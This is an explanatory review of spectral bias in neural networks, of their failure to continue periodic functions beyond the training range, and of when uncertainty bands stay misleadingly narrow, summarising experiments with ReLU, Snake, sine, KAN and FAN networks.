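# Spectral bias, extrapolation of oscillating functions, and neural network uncertainty estimates

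## What the three claims say, and the terms they use

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks trained by gradient descent to fit the slow variation in a target before the fast variation. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) reports that two groups described it independently in 2019. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues named it spectral bias in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), and Xu, Zhang and Xiao called it the frequency principle.

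Two other weaknesses appear in the same kind of experiment. Standard networks do not continue a wave beyond the range of their training data, and the error bars that various methods put around a network's predictions sometimes stay narrow where the predictions are wrong. The three claims are separate, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. It is easy to treat them as one problem because a single plot of a network failing on a sine wave can show all three weaknesses.

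### Waves and sums of waves

A sine wave has the form A sin(2πkx + φ). The amplitude A is the height of its peaks, the frequency k is the number of full cycles in one unit of x, and the phase φ sets where the wave is in its cycle at x = 0. The period is the length of one cycle, 1/k. The function sin(x), the target in many of the experiments, has amplitude 1 and period 2π, or about 6.28.

Sums of sine waves give other shapes. A triangle wave with peaks at 1 and −1, for instance, is the sum

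0.81 sin(2πx) − 0.09 sin(6πx) + 0.03 sin(10πx) − …

with frequencies 1, 3, 5 and so on, and amplitudes that shrink with the square of the frequency. The slow term alone already gives roughly the right rise and fall. The fast terms straighten the sides and sharpen the corners. Most functions that come up in practice have a decomposition of this sort over a bounded interval, whether or not they repeat, so it makes sense to ask which frequencies in a target a half-trained network has already fitted.

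Rahaman and colleagues built their targets from ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50, each with its own amplitude and a random phase. A mode is a component that training fits at its own speed, such as one of these waves.

### Networks and gradient descent

A simple network that maps one number to another computes

f(x) = b + a₁σ(w₁x + c₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + c₂) + …

Each term is one unit, which multiplies the input by a weight w, adds a constant c and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, called the activation function. The network multiplies each unit's output by a weight a and adds the results. Deeper networks pass these outputs through further layers of the same kind. The ReLU activation, max(0, u), is zero for negative u and rises in a straight line for positive u, so the graph of a ReLU network is made of connected straight segments. The tanh activation is a smooth S-shaped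 curve that rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. A sine activation keeps oscillating however large the input gets.

Training starts with random weights and adjusts them to reduce a loss, usually the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the observed values. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change with each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The loss includes only the training points, but training also changes the output elsewhere because the network uses the same weights for every input. For very wide networks, the neural tangent kernel describes how much the output elsewhere changes.

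### Among the data, in a gap, outside the range

A prediction can lie among the training points, in a gap between two regions that have data, or outside the range of the data. Only the last is extrapolation. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda, 2020) covers all three cases, with training inputs from −5 to 5, none between −1 and 1, and a plot that extends past both ends. *ELBOing Stein* (2024), a paper on Bayesian methods, scores predictions separately among the data, in the gap, and over the entire range.

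How much a gap matters depends on the wave's period. The gap in Ziyin and colleagues' layout is two units wide, which covers about a third of a cycle of sin(x) but would cover four full cycles of a wave with period 0.5.

The spacing of the points matters in the same way. Rahaman and colleagues used 200 equally spaced inputs between 0 and 1. Their fastest wave has 50 cycles over that range, so it gets four points per cycle, which is few but enough to identify it. If the points were 1/50 apart, each would fall at the same place in the cycle and the wave would look constant. A network's failure to learn the wave would then not be evidence of spectral bias, because the data would be insufficient.

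### How a method produces a band

An uncertainty band is the range around a prediction where the true value should lie according to the method used, often the mean prediction plus and minus two standard deviations. It can include two kinds of uncertainty. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the randomness of the data themselves, which more data does not reduce, and epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that comes from not knowing the right function, which more data can reduce. The jitter of a thermometer is aleatoric. If all the readings come from midday, uncertainty about the temperature at midnight is mostly epistemic. Some published bands include both kinds and some only the epistemic part, so two plots are not always comparable.

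Four methods recur in this literature.

- A deep ensemble is several networks trained on the same data from different random starts. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, recommend five by default and have each network output a mean and a noise variance. The band's variance is the average noise variance plus the variance of the means, and this disagreement among the means serves as the epistemic part.
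- Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units at each step, and Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, keep the switching on when the network makes predictions. They run the same input through many times (1,000 for their plots) and take the spread of the outputs, plus a constant for noise.
- A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights in place of single values. It starts from a prior, which the data then narrow, and the band is the spread of predictions over the weights that remain plausible. Exact computation is infeasible for modern networks, so researchers approximate, and as Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out, any guarantee of accuracy goes with the exact version.
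- A Gaussian process does without weights and puts a probability distribution directly on functions. Its kernel fixes how strongly the values at two inputs are related. Under the common kernels that relation fades with distance, so the band is narrow near the data and widens away from them.

All four bands measure spread, which is how much the functions still plausible under a method differ from one another. They do not measure how far those functions are from the truth, which is unavailable to the method. If every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake, their predictions agree, and Rudner and Toner warn that this gives a false impression of confidence.

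### The claims, and why each can hold alone

The claim about slow fitting concerns how a network fits inputs among the training data as training proceeds. If the target has low-frequency and high-frequency parts, the network fits the low-frequency parts first. Longer training may therefore repair the fit, though *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), a physics paper that relies on the effect, notes that high-frequency error often remains after the loss has levelled off. Networks also don't always learn low frequencies first. According to *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), they favour the main modes of whatever inputs they receive, so if the inputs are built around some other frequency, the network learns that frequency before lower ones.

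The claim about continuation concerns how a trained network that fits its data well behaves on inputs outside its training range. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, trained a tanh network on sin(x) from −π to π. Its average error, relative to the average height of the wave, was 0.3% in that range and 155.9% over the next full cycle. Predicting zero everywhere would have given an error of 100%. Slow fitting cannot explain this result, because the target was a single slow wave and the network had fitted it.

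When Aguilar and colleagues replaced the input x with sin x and cos x in the same architecture, the error outside the range fell to 0.3%. The claim is therefore about standard activations with the raw number as input. *Extrapolation of Periodic Functions Using Binary Encoding of Continuous Numerical Values* (2025) shows that plain networks can also continue several kinds of wave when given the input as binary digits.

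Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, treat fitting a periodic signal and continuing it as tasks of different difficulty, and find that models that can fit the signal are prone to fail at continuing it. A network can also continue a signal periodically while fitting it poorly. If a network's only inputs are sin x and cos x, its output repeats every 2π throughout training, whatever its weights. When the target has period 2π and some fast detail, such a network can miss the detail within the range of the data and repeat the same coarse fit indefinitely outside it, in which case the error outside the range comes from slow fitting and not from a separate failure to continue the signal.

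The claim about bands is that they can stay narrow where the prediction is wrong. This does not follow from a bad prediction, because a model can predict badly and still have a wide band. Gal and Ghahramani trained several models on the Mauna Loa record of atmospheric carbon dioxide, which rises and falls every year, and none of them continued the cycle. The bands of the Gaussian process and the ReLU network with dropout still widened away from the data, so a user would have had warning, but the band of the tanh network stayed bounded.

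Nor does the claim about bands depend on extrapolation. Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on a sine-like curve whose oscillations get faster towards one end. The ensemble missed the true curve at the fast end, among its own training data, and its epistemic uncertainty there remained low. (They put the poor fit down to regularisation, meaning the restraints that training places on a network to prevent overfitting, and do not invoke spectral bias.)

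Error bars can also be misleading in gaps between data points. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) compared approximations to a Bayesian neural network on data with a gap in the middle. A popular approximation, which treats the weights as independent of each other, gave error bars about as wide in the gap as at the data. A more exact method applied to the same kind of network gave wider ones in the gap, so the fault lay in the approximation. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019), the same approximation and Monte Carlo dropout were often more confident between clusters of data than at the clusters. An uncertainty band is misleading only if it fails to cover some error, but that error need not come from a high-frequency component or an oscillation that the network failed to reproduce.

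### Widening and coverage

"The band failed" can mean that the band did not widen as it should from one input to another, or that its coverage was wrong. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside the band, which should be about 95 out of 100 for a 95% band.

In a made-up example, the target is sin(x), and within the range of the data the band extends 0.05 on either side of a nearly perfect prediction. Outside that range, the prediction either settles at zero or continues the wave correctly. The coverage over a full cycle can be calculated for either case.

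| Prediction outside the data | Band, on either side | Wider than at the data? | Share of the wave inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero throughout | 0.05 | No | 3% |
| Zero throughout | 0.3 | Yes, sixfold | 19% |
| Zero throughout | 1 | Yes, twentyfold | 100% |
| The correct wave | 0.05 | No | 100% |

The sixfold widening is the case most likely to mislead a reader, because it is badly wrong as a 95% band but looks on a plot as if the method can detect the edge of its data. The widening has some use as a relative signal, since it marks these inputs as less certain than the others. A band that does not widen at all lacks even that signal. If a paper reports only that uncertainty "increases away from the data", readers cannot tell which row of the table applies.

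A band of 0.05 appears twice in the table, covering almost none of the true values in one case and all of them in the other. A narrow band outside the training data is therefore not a fault in itself. Gal and Ghahramani remark that a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel would capture the carbon dioxide cycle well, and a narrow band around that forecast would be right as long as the cycle continued. Judging whether a narrow band is right requires either true values from outside the training range or an independent reason to believe that the pattern continues.

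A band can have high coverage without being informative. The band of ±1 around zero contains the whole wave but doesn't show where the next peak will be. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues note more generally that calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual frequency, is separate from accuracy. Average coverage can also hide a failure in a gap in the data. If 95 of 100 test inputs lie among the data and five lie in a gap, a band that covers all of the 95 and none of the five has exactly 95% coverage.

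## Experiments on the order in which frequencies are learned

### Fitting a sum of ten sines

The paper that named spectral bias appeared as a preprint in 2018 and at a conference in 2019. For its main experiment, Rahaman and colleagues trained a ReLU network with six layers of 256 units on their sum of ten sines (frequencies 5 to 50), sampled at 200 points. They trained it for 80,000 steps and used all 200 points at every step, so random sampling of the data could not affect the order of learning. Every 100 steps, they measured the amplitude of each of the ten frequencies in the network's output and divided it by that frequency's amplitude in the target. A value of 0 means the network has not begun to fit a wave, and 1 means it has matched the wave's amplitude. (The measure ignores phase, so it doesn't show whether the wave is in the right place.) They averaged the values over ten runs with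 different random phases.

The network fitted the low frequencies first in both versions of the test. In one version, all ten waves had amplitude 1. In the other, the amplitudes rose from 0.1 at frequency 5 to 1 at frequency 50. A wave's initial contribution to the squared-error loss is proportional to the square of its amplitude, so the frequency-50 wave contributed 100 times as much as the frequency-5 wave. The second result therefore rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that training just removes the largest error first.

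Rahaman and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight separately. According to Victorita Dolean's *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures*, this adaptation rescales the rates at which frequencies are learned, which such an experiment is meant to measure. Dolean therefore used plain gradient descent, with ten sines of frequency 1 to 10 and a simplified model of 64 ReLU units in which training adjusts only the output weights. The order was the same, and the frequency learned most slowly took about 190,000 times as long as the fastest to reach 90% of its final amplitude. Some of this difference may reflect a shortage of units, because even the fully trained model reached only 58% of the target amplitude at frequency 10.

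In *Training behavior of deep neural network in frequency domain*, Xu, Zhang and Xiao (2018) also found this order, which they call the frequency principle, with various network structures, activation functions and training algorithms. Rahaman and colleagues credit this as concurrent work. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), Xu's group compared the average error in the low and high parts of the spectrum, while Rahaman's group followed individual frequencies.

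A follow-up paper, *Frequency Principle* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), reported the same low-to-high order on the image collections MNIST and CIFAR10 and in VGG16, a deep image-recognition network. It also noted that most conventional iterative methods for solving equations, such as the Jacobi method, remove high-frequency errors faster, so not every step-by-step fitting procedure learns low frequencies first. The low-to-high order does not require plain gradient descent either. A review, *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (Xu, Zhang and Cai, 2025), cites evidence of the same bias under quasi-Newton training, which uses estimates of the loss's curvature as well as its gradient.

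### Disturbing the weights

Rahaman and colleagues also tested which frequencies a trained network loses first when its weights change. They trained the same architecture on nine sines of equal amplitude, with frequencies from 10 to 50, until it converged. Then they shifted all the weights together by a given distance in a random direction and measured how much of each frequency was left, averaging over 100 directions. As the distance grew, the high frequencies faded first.

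They conclude that a network can express a fast wave only if its weights are finely tuned to one another, so the weights that produce one occupy a small part of the space of possible weights. This makes the order of learning less surprising, because a small region should take longer to find. It is not direct evidence about that order, because the experiment changes the weights only after training.

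### Noisy labels on images of digits

Images have too many inputs for a direct calculation of the spectrum (784 pixels each in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits), so Rahaman and colleagues used an indirect test. They trained the network to output 0 for one class of digit and 1 for another, and added a wave, β sin(k‖x‖), to these targets as noise. Here β is the wave's height, k is its frequency, and ‖x‖ is the length of the image treated as a vector of pixel values, which is larger for images with more ink. They then scored the network on other images with clean labels.

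If networks learn low frequencies first, low-frequency noise should harm the result from the start, whereas high-frequency noise should leave a period in which the network has learned the digits but not yet the noise. The results matched this prediction, with stronger low-frequency noise worsening the best score. With high-frequency noise, the error on clean labels fell early and rose again later, and the strength of the noise had little effect on the lowest error.

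A further test replaced sine waves with a set of functions that similarly oscillate more and more but are easier to compute on image data. The network matched the clean labels at around step 200, when the error also dipped, and then went on to learn the noise. These tests are weaker evidence than the sum-of-sines experiment because they rely on constructed noise or a substitute for frequency. However, they show the effect on real images, where it gives a reason to stop training early.

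### How much longer a fast wave takes

Rahaman's experiment shows the order in which frequencies are learned, but not how training time grows with frequency. Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019) measured this in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* by training networks on one wave at a time. Each input was a point on a circle, given by its coordinates, and the target was a wave with k cycles around the circle. They counted the epochs (passes through the 1,001 training points) until the error fell to 5% of its initial value, then estimated how this count grew with k.

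| Network | Inputs | Training time grows as |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 4,000 units, no added constants | Circle | k^2.15 (even k only) |
| One hidden layer of 4,000 units | Circle | k^1.94 |
| Five hidden layers of 256 units | Circle | k^1.94 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers of 256 units | Circle | k^2.11 |
| One hidden layer of 16,000 units | Sphere | k^2.87 |
| Residual network, ten hidden layers of 256 units | Sphere | k^3.13 |

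A residual network has extra connections that skip layers. On the circle, all four exponents are close to 2, the value Basri and colleagues had derived for very wide networks with a single hidden layer. Doubling the frequency therefore makes training about four times as long, and going from frequency 5 to frequency 50 makes it about 100 times as long. On a sphere, the exponent is close to 3, so the same tenfold increase makes training about 1,000 times as long. In a classification version of the circle task, which used a different loss, training time grew as k^2.34, where k is the frequency.

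Each network had only one wave to learn, so competition between components cannot explain the delay. Basri and colleagues also show a network learning two waves together, with frequencies 4 and 14. It fitted the slow wave after 50 epochs but took about 22,000 to fit the whole function. The gap is far larger than the factor of 12 that a k² rule gives, perhaps because a complete fit is a stricter standard than 5% error.

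The first row lists "even k only" because, as Basri and colleagues proved, a network with one hidden layer and without the constants c inside its units cannot represent odd frequencies from 3 upwards on the circle. Such a network can learn a wave with four cycles but not one with three, however long it trains. Like the failures caused by training points spaced too far apart, this is not evidence of spectral bias, and in this example the network fails on the lower frequency.

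Duraisamy (2026), in *Predictivity and Utility of Neural Surrogates of Multiscale PDEs*, found nearly the same exponent by a different method, computing the neural tangent kernel of a four-layer tanh network with 128 hidden units on 256 points between 0 and 1. The kernel's eigenvalue at each frequency predicts how fast training will remove the error at that frequency. The eigenvalues fell with frequency k as k^−2.01.

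Duraisamy then trained the network on four sines of equal amplitude, with frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 15. The network needed 158 times as many iterations to learn the highest frequency as the lowest. From the kernel's eigenvalues alone, one would expect a ratio of about 230, which is the right order of magnitude but almost 50% too high.

The exponents are also relevant to a disagreement about activation functions. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* argues that activations with kinks, such as ReLU, weaken the bias. However, the exponents are near 2 for both Basri's ReLU networks and Duraisamy's smooth tanh network, which gives no sign of a large difference in the rate. The comparison is imperfect because the inputs lie on a circle in one case and an interval in the other.

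*Balancing Frequencies and Pixels in Flow Matching* (2026) found the same order when training a small network to generate images made of two patterns, one slow and one fast. The network learned the slow pattern quickly, but the fast one was still missing at the end of training. The paper quotes a learning speed that falls only as 1/k, a gentler decline than Basri or Duraisamy measured.

### Networks that reduce the bias

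Making a standard network wider does not seem to reduce spectral bias much. Duraisamy notes that extra width shifts the eigenvalues but generally preserves the rate at which they fall. *Spectral Energy Centroid* (2026), a study of networks that store a signal such as an image as a function of its coordinates, found that width had a negligible effect on the bias of most architectures, but that deeper networks favoured higher frequencies.

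The form of the input matters more. In another of Rahaman's experiments, the inputs lay along a flower-shaped curve in the plane, and the target was a sum of waves with frequencies from 20 to 200 along that curve. The bias weakened as the number of petals increased. The network receives positions in the plane, and a wave that oscillates quickly along a winding curve can vary slowly across the plane. The claim that networks learn low frequencies first therefore refers to frequency with respect to the network's inputs.

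**Kolmogorov-Arnold networks** (KANs), proposed in 2024, replace the fixed activation function with a separate adjustable curve on every connection. Each curve is made of short polynomial pieces joined at the points of a grid. In *On the expressiveness and spectral bias of KANs*, Wang, Siegel and colleagues (2024) repeated Rahaman's ten-sine test with these networks. KANs with a fine enough grid and enough layers learned almost all the frequencies at the same time within 8,000 steps, while ordinary ReLU networks, including deep and wide ones, still had difficulty with the high frequencies after 80,000. Both kinds of network were trained with Adam, so Dolean's caution applies here too.

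The tenfold reduction in steps reduces training time by less than that, because each step is usually slower. *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review, lists comparisons with ordinary networks, most of which report slower training per step, in one case by a factor of ten. When Wang and colleagues fitted random functions of varying roughness, Kolmogorov-Arnold networks were more accurate than ordinary networks on the rough functions but less accurate on the smooth ones. They were also more prone to overfitting, as expected of a method that no longer learns fast noise last, and reducing the problem took ten times as much data. The number of grid points also limits the highest frequency that a single layer can learn.

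**Gated ReLU networks.** Dolean's remedy multiplies each ReLU unit by a small triangular window, so the unit is active only over a short stretch of the input. With about the same number of units as before, the ratio of the slowest learning time to the fastest fell from 190,000 to 4.5. Across five targets, this ratio ranged from 2.8 to 6.6 with gating and from 6 to 5,800,000 without it.

Those figures come from models in which only the output weights are trained. Dolean also trained the hidden units. Within 4,250 iterations, the gated network reached 90% of the target amplitude at all ten frequencies, while the ungated network reached that level only at the lowest frequency. These results are probably a better guide to practice, though no theorem covers them.

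The method has so far been shown only for functions of one variable, and the number of windows limits the frequencies it can resolve. Its effect also depends on the loss. When Dolean trained on a loss that involves the function's slope, as is common when solving differential equations, gating reversed the order and made the lowest frequency the slowest to learn, by a factor of 11. Without gating, the spread was 2.2. Correcting the reversal required a preconditioner, which rescales the optimiser's training steps, and this reduced the spread to 4.4.

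**Sine activations and continued fractions.** *CFNN* (2026) compares the errors that remain after training in the low and high parts of the spectrum, not the order in which frequencies were learned. An ordinary network had a relative error of 0.021 at low frequencies and 0.039 at high ones. SIREN, a network with sine activations, cut the high-frequency error to 0.023, but its low-frequency error of 0.032 was the highest of all the methods tested. It also added spurious ripples where the target was smooth. The paper's own design, built from continued fractions, had errors of about 0.01 in both parts.

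Several of these remedies involve choosing a setting related to frequency before training starts, such as the fineness of a grid or the number of windows. Duraisamy similarly writes that Fourier features and sine activations can speed up learning considerably when the relevant range of frequencies is known in advance, but help less when the frequencies change over time, as in turbulence.

### Speed inside the data, and inputs outside it

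These experiments measure how quickly a network fits a wave where it has data. Rahaman and colleagues evaluated the network on the same 200 points used for training, so their main result does not cover even the spaces between those points. Basri and colleagues placed their training data on a circle, where moving past the last training point leads back to the first, so there is no region beyond the data to test. They also show one network filling a gap in its data with a low-frequency curve, although a more direct path was available. This suggests that the bias affects how networks fill gaps, but one example cannot show how often the low-frequency curve would be correct.

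Removing spectral bias would not make a network extrapolate a wave either. In Dolean's gated model, the windows cover only the interval from 0 to 1, and each unit outputs zero outside its window. The model therefore outputs zero for any input above 1, even after it has learned all ten frequencies at nearly the same speed.

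## Experiments on continuing a wave beyond the data

### Standard activations

In 2020, Ziyin and colleagues ran the experiment that later papers on this claim build on. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 512 units to fit x, tanh(x), sin(x) and x² on inputs from −5 to 5 with a gap in the middle. They trained each network 21 times from different random starts.

Outside the data, the ReLU networks continued in a straight line and the tanh networks levelled off, largely regardless of the target function. The paper also proves that this must happen far enough from the data. A straight line is correct when the target is x, and levelling off is correct when the target is tanh(x), but neither matches sin(x).

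Ten units of x hold only about 1.6 cycles of sin(x), so the data arguably barely show that the wave repeats. In *Periodic Signal Recovery with Regularized Sine Neural Networks*, Robin, Scaman and Lelarge (2022) used data covering about three cycles of a simple cosine. They prove that noiseless values over at least two full periods are enough to determine one continuous periodic function, even when the period is unknown. ReLU networks fitted the three cycles but then continued in a straight line, missing even the first period outside the data.

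Data that cover less than two periods can themselves cause errors. In *Neural Mode Decomposition based on Fourier neural network and frequency clustering* (2021), a network built from sine waves was trained on a single period of one signal and learned a wrong frequency.

### An activation that keeps oscillating

The obvious remedy is an activation function that oscillates. *Fourier Learning Machines* (Rubel, Meyers and Nicolosi, 2025) traces networks modelled on Fourier series back to 1988. Networks with oscillating activations are difficult to train. Shifting the input to a sine unit by 2π leaves its output unchanged, and Ziyin and colleagues argue that this gives the loss infinitely many local minima, where every small change to the weights makes the fit worse although a much better fit exists elsewhere.

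Their alternative, Snake, adds a ripple to a straight line:

Snake(u) = u + sin²(au)/a = u − cos(2au)/(2a) + 1/(2a)

The slope is 1 + sin(2au), which is never negative, so the function never decreases. The constant a sets the ripple's frequency. A unit's input is u = wx + c, so the ripple has aw/π cycles per unit of x. Training adjusts w, so a network can tune its frequencies even when a is fixed.

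A network of Snake units can still produce a level wave, because the straight-line parts of two units with weights w and −w cancel while their ripples add up. Ziyin and colleagues prove that a wide enough Snake network can approximate any well-behaved periodic function over the entire number line. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but not that training will find them, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it does.

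On sin(x), with a = 10, the Snake network learned the right frequency and kept to it in the gap and outside the data, though its amplitude was slightly off. The choice of a mattered for harder targets. On sin(x) + sin(4x)/4, a network with a = 1 treated the faster term as noise, while one with a = 16 appeared to learn it. The paper recommends values of a from 5 to 50 for tasks that are likely to be periodic, and 0.5 as the default otherwise. Choosing a therefore requires a rough idea of the frequencies to expect, though the user doesn't have to supply the period.

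Ziyin and colleagues also tested networks on real data, the weekly average temperature on Minamitorishima, an island south of Tokyo. They used two hidden layers of 100 units and trained a along with the weights. The ReLU and tanh networks failed to fit the record properly and gave no meaningful forecast, but the Snake network continued it with the correct period.

A smaller test used 25 readings of one person's body temperature over ten days, with none between midnight and 8 a.m. The Snake network still predicted a daily low at about 4 a.m., when body temperature is normally lowest. No readings were held out to check the forecast, so the result is only an encouraging illustration.

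An activation that favours cycles can mislead, because it continues them whether or not they recur. Trained on a US stock market index from 1995 to January 2020, the Snake network had the lowest error of the methods compared over the next four months (0.0089, against 0.0113 for ReLU). It also forecast a recession lasting until early 2022, which Ziyin and colleagues link to a business cycle of eight to ten years, but US share prices were back at record highs by August 2020.

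Snake does not remove spectral bias. On the stock index, the network first learned a nearly straight line, then the slow movements, then the fast ones.

### Known and unknown periods

Two years later, Belcak and Wattenhofer tested Snake and its rivals on a common benchmark and came to a much less favourable view. They distinguish three levels of difficulty:

- **L1:** fit a periodic signal, with no extrapolation.
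- **L2:** continue the signal, with the period at least approximately known beforehand.
- **L3:** continue the signal and learn the period from the data.

The levels help in comparing papers, because many successes reported as learning periodicity are at L2. For example, Aguilar's network received sin x and cos x as inputs, which already contained the period.

The benchmark signals were combinations of sine, square, sawtooth and other waves, with periods between 0.5 and 1. Training covered five periods on each side of zero, and the test covered the next five on each side. All values lay between −1 and 1. The feedforward networks had 64 hidden units. Belcak and Wattenhofer ran every experiment with six optimisers and found no significant difference between them. Their noiseless results are the safest to use, because the tables for noisy signals and for signals with a trend contain some identical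 rows.

| Model | Mean squared error outside the data |
|---|---|
| x + sin(x) activation | 5.095 |
| Snake, trainable a | 0.391 |
| Snake, fixed a | 0.375 |
| Sine activation | 0.209 |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.081 |
| LSTM | 0.076 |
| GRU | 0.071 |
| Best population search | 0.046 |

Predicting zero everywhere would give an error of 0.5 on a pure sine wave of amplitude 1. The benchmark signals are more varied, so the comparison is rough, but Snake's error of 0.375 suggests that it captured little of the signal. The plain sine activation did better, despite its reputation for being hard to train. The x + sin(x) networks had an error above 5 on signals that stay between −1 and 1, which means their predictions went far outside that range, presumably because their linear parts did not cancel.

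The recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU, have a built-in memory and were given a different task. Each takes a short run of recent values (seven in the benchmark), predicts the next one, and then uses its own predictions as inputs for later ones. It doesn't need its distance from the training data as an input. When Belcak and Wattenhofer gave a GRU the position x directly, it fitted the signal well, even with noise, but failed to continue it. The advantage in the table therefore comes from the form of the input, not from the GRU architecture.

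The GRU's errors build up because it works from its own predictions. The most common fault was a slightly wrong frequency. Stretching or squeezing the GRU's predictions by up to 5% along the x-axis reduced their distance-weighted error from 0.072 to 0.061.

The population search is closer to informed guessing. It starts with eight small networks, each with its own guess p at the period and with x mod p (the position within the guessed cycle) as an input. Over ten generations, it keeps the guesses that fit best on held-out points from the training range and tries new values between them. The winning networks have the period built into their input, so the search turns an L3 problem into several L2 problems. The first guesses also helped, because they were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, the same range from which the benchmark drew the true periods.

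Ziyin and colleagues had reported the opposite ranking, with Snake well ahead of a simple recurrent network. Their comparison used a recurrent network with ReLU units and 100 steps of sin(0.1x), again only about 1.6 cycles. A single clean sine is the easiest case for Snake, and such a short record gives a recurrent network little repetition to learn from. Belcak and Wattenhofer's networks had ten cycles of more complicated shapes to learn from, so their result is better evidence about periodic signals in general, but it doesn't contradict Snake's earlier success on single sine waves.

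### Why training stops at the wrong frequency

A single trainable frequency shows the problem most clearly. Suppose the target is a sine wave and the model is another sine wave of the same height, in step with it at the middle of the training range, with only its frequency left to learn. Let d be the difference between the two, counted in cycles over the whole training range. If that range holds many cycles, the mean squared error is close to

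1 − sin(πd)/(πd)

The error is 0 when the frequencies match and rises to a peak of 1.22 when the model is off by about 1.4 cycles. It then falls to 0.87 at about 2.5 cycles, and further out there are more dips, each shallower than the last. Because gradient descent only moves in the direction that lowers the error, a model that starts within about 1.4 cycles of the target reaches the correct frequency, while one that starts further away gets stuck in a dip.

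The starting frequency therefore has to be within about 14% of the true one when the data contain ten cycles, and within 1.4% when they contain 100. More cycles determine the frequency more precisely but make it harder for gradient descent to find.

Belcak and Wattenhofer saw this happen with a single Snake unit. The target was a Snake function with a = 1, and the unit's a started between 0.7 and 1.3. Most runs settled in local minima near their starting values, and only a small minority reached 1. Larger Snake networks instead tended to increase a. The height of Snake's ripple is 1/a, so a large a makes the function almost a straight line, and the network then interpolates between the training points without finding the cycle.

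This may also explain why fixing a made little difference in the benchmark (0.375 against 0.391), since the weight w remains trainable and affects the frequency in the same way.

Many units give many starting guesses at the frequency, but they can also fit the training data without continuing the wave beyond it. Robin and colleagues tracked every unit of a sine network during training. With random starting frequencies, few units began near the high frequencies. With more varied starting frequencies, the network fitted the data very well by combining many neighbouring frequencies, each with a small amplitude. Their sum looked periodic inside the training range but not outside it. When the starting frequencies were very close together, the learned function nearly matched the wave inside the range and was close to zero everywhere else.

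Their remedy has two parts. The starting frequencies are evenly spaced so that neighbours differ by half a cycle over the training range. With enough units, one of them always starts within a quarter of a cycle of the target. A penalty then favours a few large amplitudes over many small ones, and it fades during training so that it doesn't distort the final fit. On a single cosine, the network's error stayed low past 100 periods and was several orders of magnitude lower than that of the competing methods, which included Snake. On a target made of 25 related waves, the error grew with distance because the learned frequencies were not exact multiples of one another.

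This L3 success shows that sine networks can learn an unknown period if the training suits the problem. However, the network took 13 to 20 minutes, while a periodogram, a standard calculation of how strongly each frequency is present in the data, estimated the frequency in under a second. Robin and colleagues present their method as a counterexample for theorists and do not claim that it is ready for realistic tasks.

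In practice it may be easier to estimate the period first and then supply it, provided the estimate is good. If the frequency is off by 1%, the prediction is half a cycle out after 50 cycles and has troughs where the target has peaks. With a 10% error, this happens after five cycles.

Aguilar and colleagues measured the effect on a target that repeats along each of several inputs. With sine and cosine inputs at the exact frequency, the error outside the data was 0.008. With frequencies 10% too low, the error was 0.258, less than half the 0.554 with raw inputs. However, supplying exact sines and cosines for only some of the inputs gave errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 when none were supplied.

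The wrong frequency could not be detected from the fit to the training data. Inside the training range, the network whose frequency was off by 10% had a slightly lower error than the one with the exact frequency (0.004 against 0.008). Ordinary cross-validation can fail in the same way, because it holds out points from among the training data. In 300 trials on sin(x), it selected sine and cosine inputs over polynomial or raw ones 81% of the time. Holding out a strip just beyond the end of the training data selected sine and cosine inputs every time.

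Learning the frequency during training was also unreliable in these experiments. In a task where labels repeat after a fixed number of positions in a sequence, an encoding with the exact period gave an average error of at most about 0.2% outside the training range, across three architectures. Every other encoding, including those with learned frequencies, had errors between about 5.5% and 99%, compared with 99.6% for guessing.

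### Fourier Analysis Networks

*FAN* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Fourier Analysis Network, the best-known recent design with learned frequencies. In each layer except the last, a quarter of the outputs are sines, a quarter are cosines of the same quantities, and the other half use a standard activation. This mixture is meant to avoid a problem with stacking plain Fourier layers, which is that only the last layer would set the amplitudes.

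FAN learns the weights inside its sines and cosines during training, so nobody supplies the period. In that sense, Dong and colleagues did test it with an unknown period. Their plots show FAN continuing several periodic functions beyond the data, while an ordinary network, a Kolmogorov-Arnold network and a Transformer (the architecture behind large language models) all fail to do so. Another plot shows FAN doing better than Snake.

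Learned frequencies helped a network fit x mod 5, a sawtooth with period 5. FAN, which learns its frequencies, had a loss of 0.17. A network that received sin x and cos x, which have period 6.28, still had a loss of 2.08 after 200 passes through the data. If the loss is the mean squared error, predicting the average everywhere would do equally well. Fixed inputs with the wrong period can thus prevent a network from even fitting the data, though this test doesn't measure extrapolation.

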